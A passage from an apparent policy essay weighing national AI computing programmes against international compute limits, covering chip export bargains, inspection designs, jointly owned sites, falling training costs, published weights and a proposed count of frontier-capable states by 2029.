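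A government that has paid for a training site has more reason to resist limits on training. The site's investors expect models to keep improving, and the national AI company will lobby against a ban. If the government expects a ban, it may stockpile chips and keep some in military data centres, which few states would open to a rival's inspectors.

Barnett considers much of this hard to reverse and doubts that anyone will recognise the point of no return before passing it. *The Closing Window* therefore recommends limiting direct sales of chips to small buyers, who would instead get remote access to large cloud data centres. This policy is meant to improve safety, but it would make small states depend on others for computing power and leave them exposed to the cut-offs they fear.

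The argument is strongest for a government that wants to be nearly certain that nobody is training a dangerous model. A government that relies mainly on liability law or on companies' own safety reports needs much less monitoring, so it loses less when chips spread.

### Why national programmes may do little harm

Most national programmes use far less computing power than frontier developers. In 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. Only three came from outside the United States and China, two from France's Mistral and one from the Saudi oil company Aramco. Training Switzerland's Apertus took about a sixteenth of the operations set as the former American threshold. Adapting someone else's open-weight model takes far less computing power than training a new one.

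Large national sites are also the easiest to monitor. A site with 100,000 H100s would use about 100 megawatts, ten times the power use at which satellites can detect a site, and the EU has published a tender for its sites. Hidden sites are more likely to be small. Private buyers also spread chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so stopping national programmes would still leave many chips to track.

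Refusing to sell chips also has drawbacks. A state that cannot buy American chips may buy Chinese ones, smuggle them or hide its work. The Chinese alternative is still much weaker at the largest scale. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, the largest American site. A refusal could therefore delay a state's programme, but the seller would lose its chance to ask for inspections in return. Brazil and Argentina built enrichment plants in secret after suppliers refused them, and opened the plants to inspection once they could keep them. The example of two neighbours with small programmes is weak evidence for how a state with a frontier AI site would behave.

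Supporters of national programmes also argue, with less evidence, that states with their own capability will have a stake in the rules. The memo from Stanford FSI reports that cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue AI have not been central to debates about sovereignty. Many governments regard these dangers as remote, and saw the withdrawal of Fable 5 mainly as proof that Washington had a "kill switch". A government that owned a model capable of causing these dangers might take them more seriously, or it might equally decide that its own model was safe and that the rules were meant to hold it back.

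### Cheaper training and published weights

A compute limit gets weaker with time, whether or not more states build data centres. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous ability now takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 100,000 chips running for 29 days. After about two years at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast rate, 10,000 chips could do the same job in 29 days, and satellites might not detect a site that small.

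A growing number of models pass any fixed threshold. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10<sup>25</sup> by the end of 2028. A regulator with limited staff would want to raise its threshold to keep the number of models manageable, but would have a reason to lower it as models need less computing power to reach the same capability.

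Developers can also get more out of a smaller model by giving it more time to work on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds count only the computing power used in training. In its example, an ability that would normally take 10<sup>26</sup> training operations might take only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts.

Published weights are an even harder problem, because if someone published a catastrophically dangerous model, a limit on training would come too late. Inspectors would have to watch every group of chips able to run the model, including the tax ministry's 64 chips, which would be harmless under a training limit. Safety and sovereignty conflict most directly here, because a model stored on local machines is also a state's cheapest protection against a cut-off.

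### Designs that combine national capability with common limits

Some proposals would let states build AI at home under shared limits. A supplier could provide chips in return for inspections, or several states could own a site together. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), published by the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes a third design that would leave ordinary AI to each state and have states govern only extreme risks together.

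| Design | Who verifies | What a violator loses | Effect of published weights | Effect of cheaper training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in return for inspection | An international agency or the supplier's government | New chips, but not the ones it already has | Chips already delivered can run the model | Old chips become sufficient for a banned run |
| Jointly owned sites | The partners, ideally with an outside agency | Its share of the computing time | Members can run the model elsewhere | Members can train alone at home |
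| ICT4Peace proposal | Nobody yet | Possibly the access that others promised it | Limits on new models cannot recall old ones | The threshold needs regular review |

Some proposals would give states chips in return for inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the researcher Belfield's plan for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT and an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. Frazier proposes tiered agreements that would also include regular inspections, with scarce chips as a reward. The UAE's security terms are a bilateral version, in which the United States both supplies the chips and judges whether the terms are met.

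A violator could turn to another seller unless the suppliers acted together. Ten governments, including the United States, India, Japan and the UAE, took a small step towards this in November 2026, when they signed a declaration in San Francisco on preventing unauthorised transfers and misuse of AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The bargain could even extend to the EU, whose planned sites also depend on American chips.

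Inspectors would have to be thorough. If the operator of a site with 100,000 chips left a tenth of the site's computing time unexplained, it could hide a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a month. The sanction would also take effect slowly, since an operator that already had its chips could finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations before it missed a delivery.

A remote kill switch would work faster, and four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one. But a state that built a data centre so that no foreigner could switch it off would have little reason to accept a kill switch. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that some ways of verifying chip use could allow far-reaching control, and suggests limiting the regulator to data that the owner agrees to send. That limit would make inspection easier to accept, but it would rule out the kill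 switch, which is the fastest sanction.

**Jointly owned sites** would leave fewer places for inspectors to watch and thieves to attack. The EU's plan is only partly a model, because the participating states will be customers of the sites and will have no automatic right to see what other users are training.

A joint site would need engineers from each partner with access to the job records to serve as a safeguard, much as ABACC sends Argentine and Brazilian inspectors to each other's plants. It would also need an outside inspector, because all the partners might want the same forbidden model. The host would keep physical control of the machines, so a partner's threat to withdraw might not stop the host from using them alone.

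**The ICT4Peace proposal** borrows from bank regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system, and left other banks to national rules. Stauffacher would similarly limit binding AI rules to loss of human control and to biological, cyber and military misuse. The rules would cover only models that were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations and showed abilities well beyond those of earlier models. Technical standards would be voluntary, and each state would set its own policy on data, content and industry. Poorer states would get help adapting open models and building regional computing centres in return for accepting the binding rules.

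Stauffacher thinks national control of data centres is largely compatible with cooperation, but expects attempts to train frontier models at home to cause more rivalry. This distinction is useful for a state that only wants to run stored models, but harder to maintain for a large site, because the same 100,000 chips can run models for hospitals one month and perform 10<sup>26</sup> training operations the next. Only inspection could show which they were doing, and the proposal includes no inspectorate. A UN scientific panel would review the threshold but not visit data centres.

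The proposal also lacks an explicit penalty. Donors could withhold the promised help from a violator, but the states most able to break the rules would need it least. The proposal's test of a model's abilities partly solves the problem of a fixed threshold, but developers can run the full test only after training, when the weights already exist.

### A count that could settle the dispute

The two sides disagree partly about how many states will reach the frontier. Epoch AI treats a model as near the frontier if its training took more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Observers could count how many governments other than those of the United States and China have such a model by the end of 2029, trained on their own territory by a domestic developer. By then, the European sites will have operated for more than a year if they open on time. Forecasters could also predict this number,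 since the RAND Forecasting Initiative already asks whether anyone will train a model with 10<sup>27</sup> operations by June 2027. Secret training runs would make the count uncertain.

If the answer is none or one, national programmes will have added few parties to a frontier agreement, and concern about training will be a poor reason to deny states their own machines. If it is five or more, Barnett's warning will look right, and whether those states admit inspectors will matter a great deal. A low number seems more likely. A tenth of the largest run in mid-2028 might be 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which would occupy a European site for almost ten months even with chips five times as fast as the H100. EuroHPC JU intends the sites to serve researchers, public authorities and companies of all sizes, so a single developer would probably need political backing to get that much time.

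The number of governments that own the largest computing sites will matter less if dangerous models come to need much less computing power to train. Observers should also record the smallest training run that produces a particular dangerous ability, such as completing the simulated network attack used to test Kimi K3. If a model could gain that ability from a month of training on 10,000 chips, a rule that covered only the largest sites would not apply to that training run.
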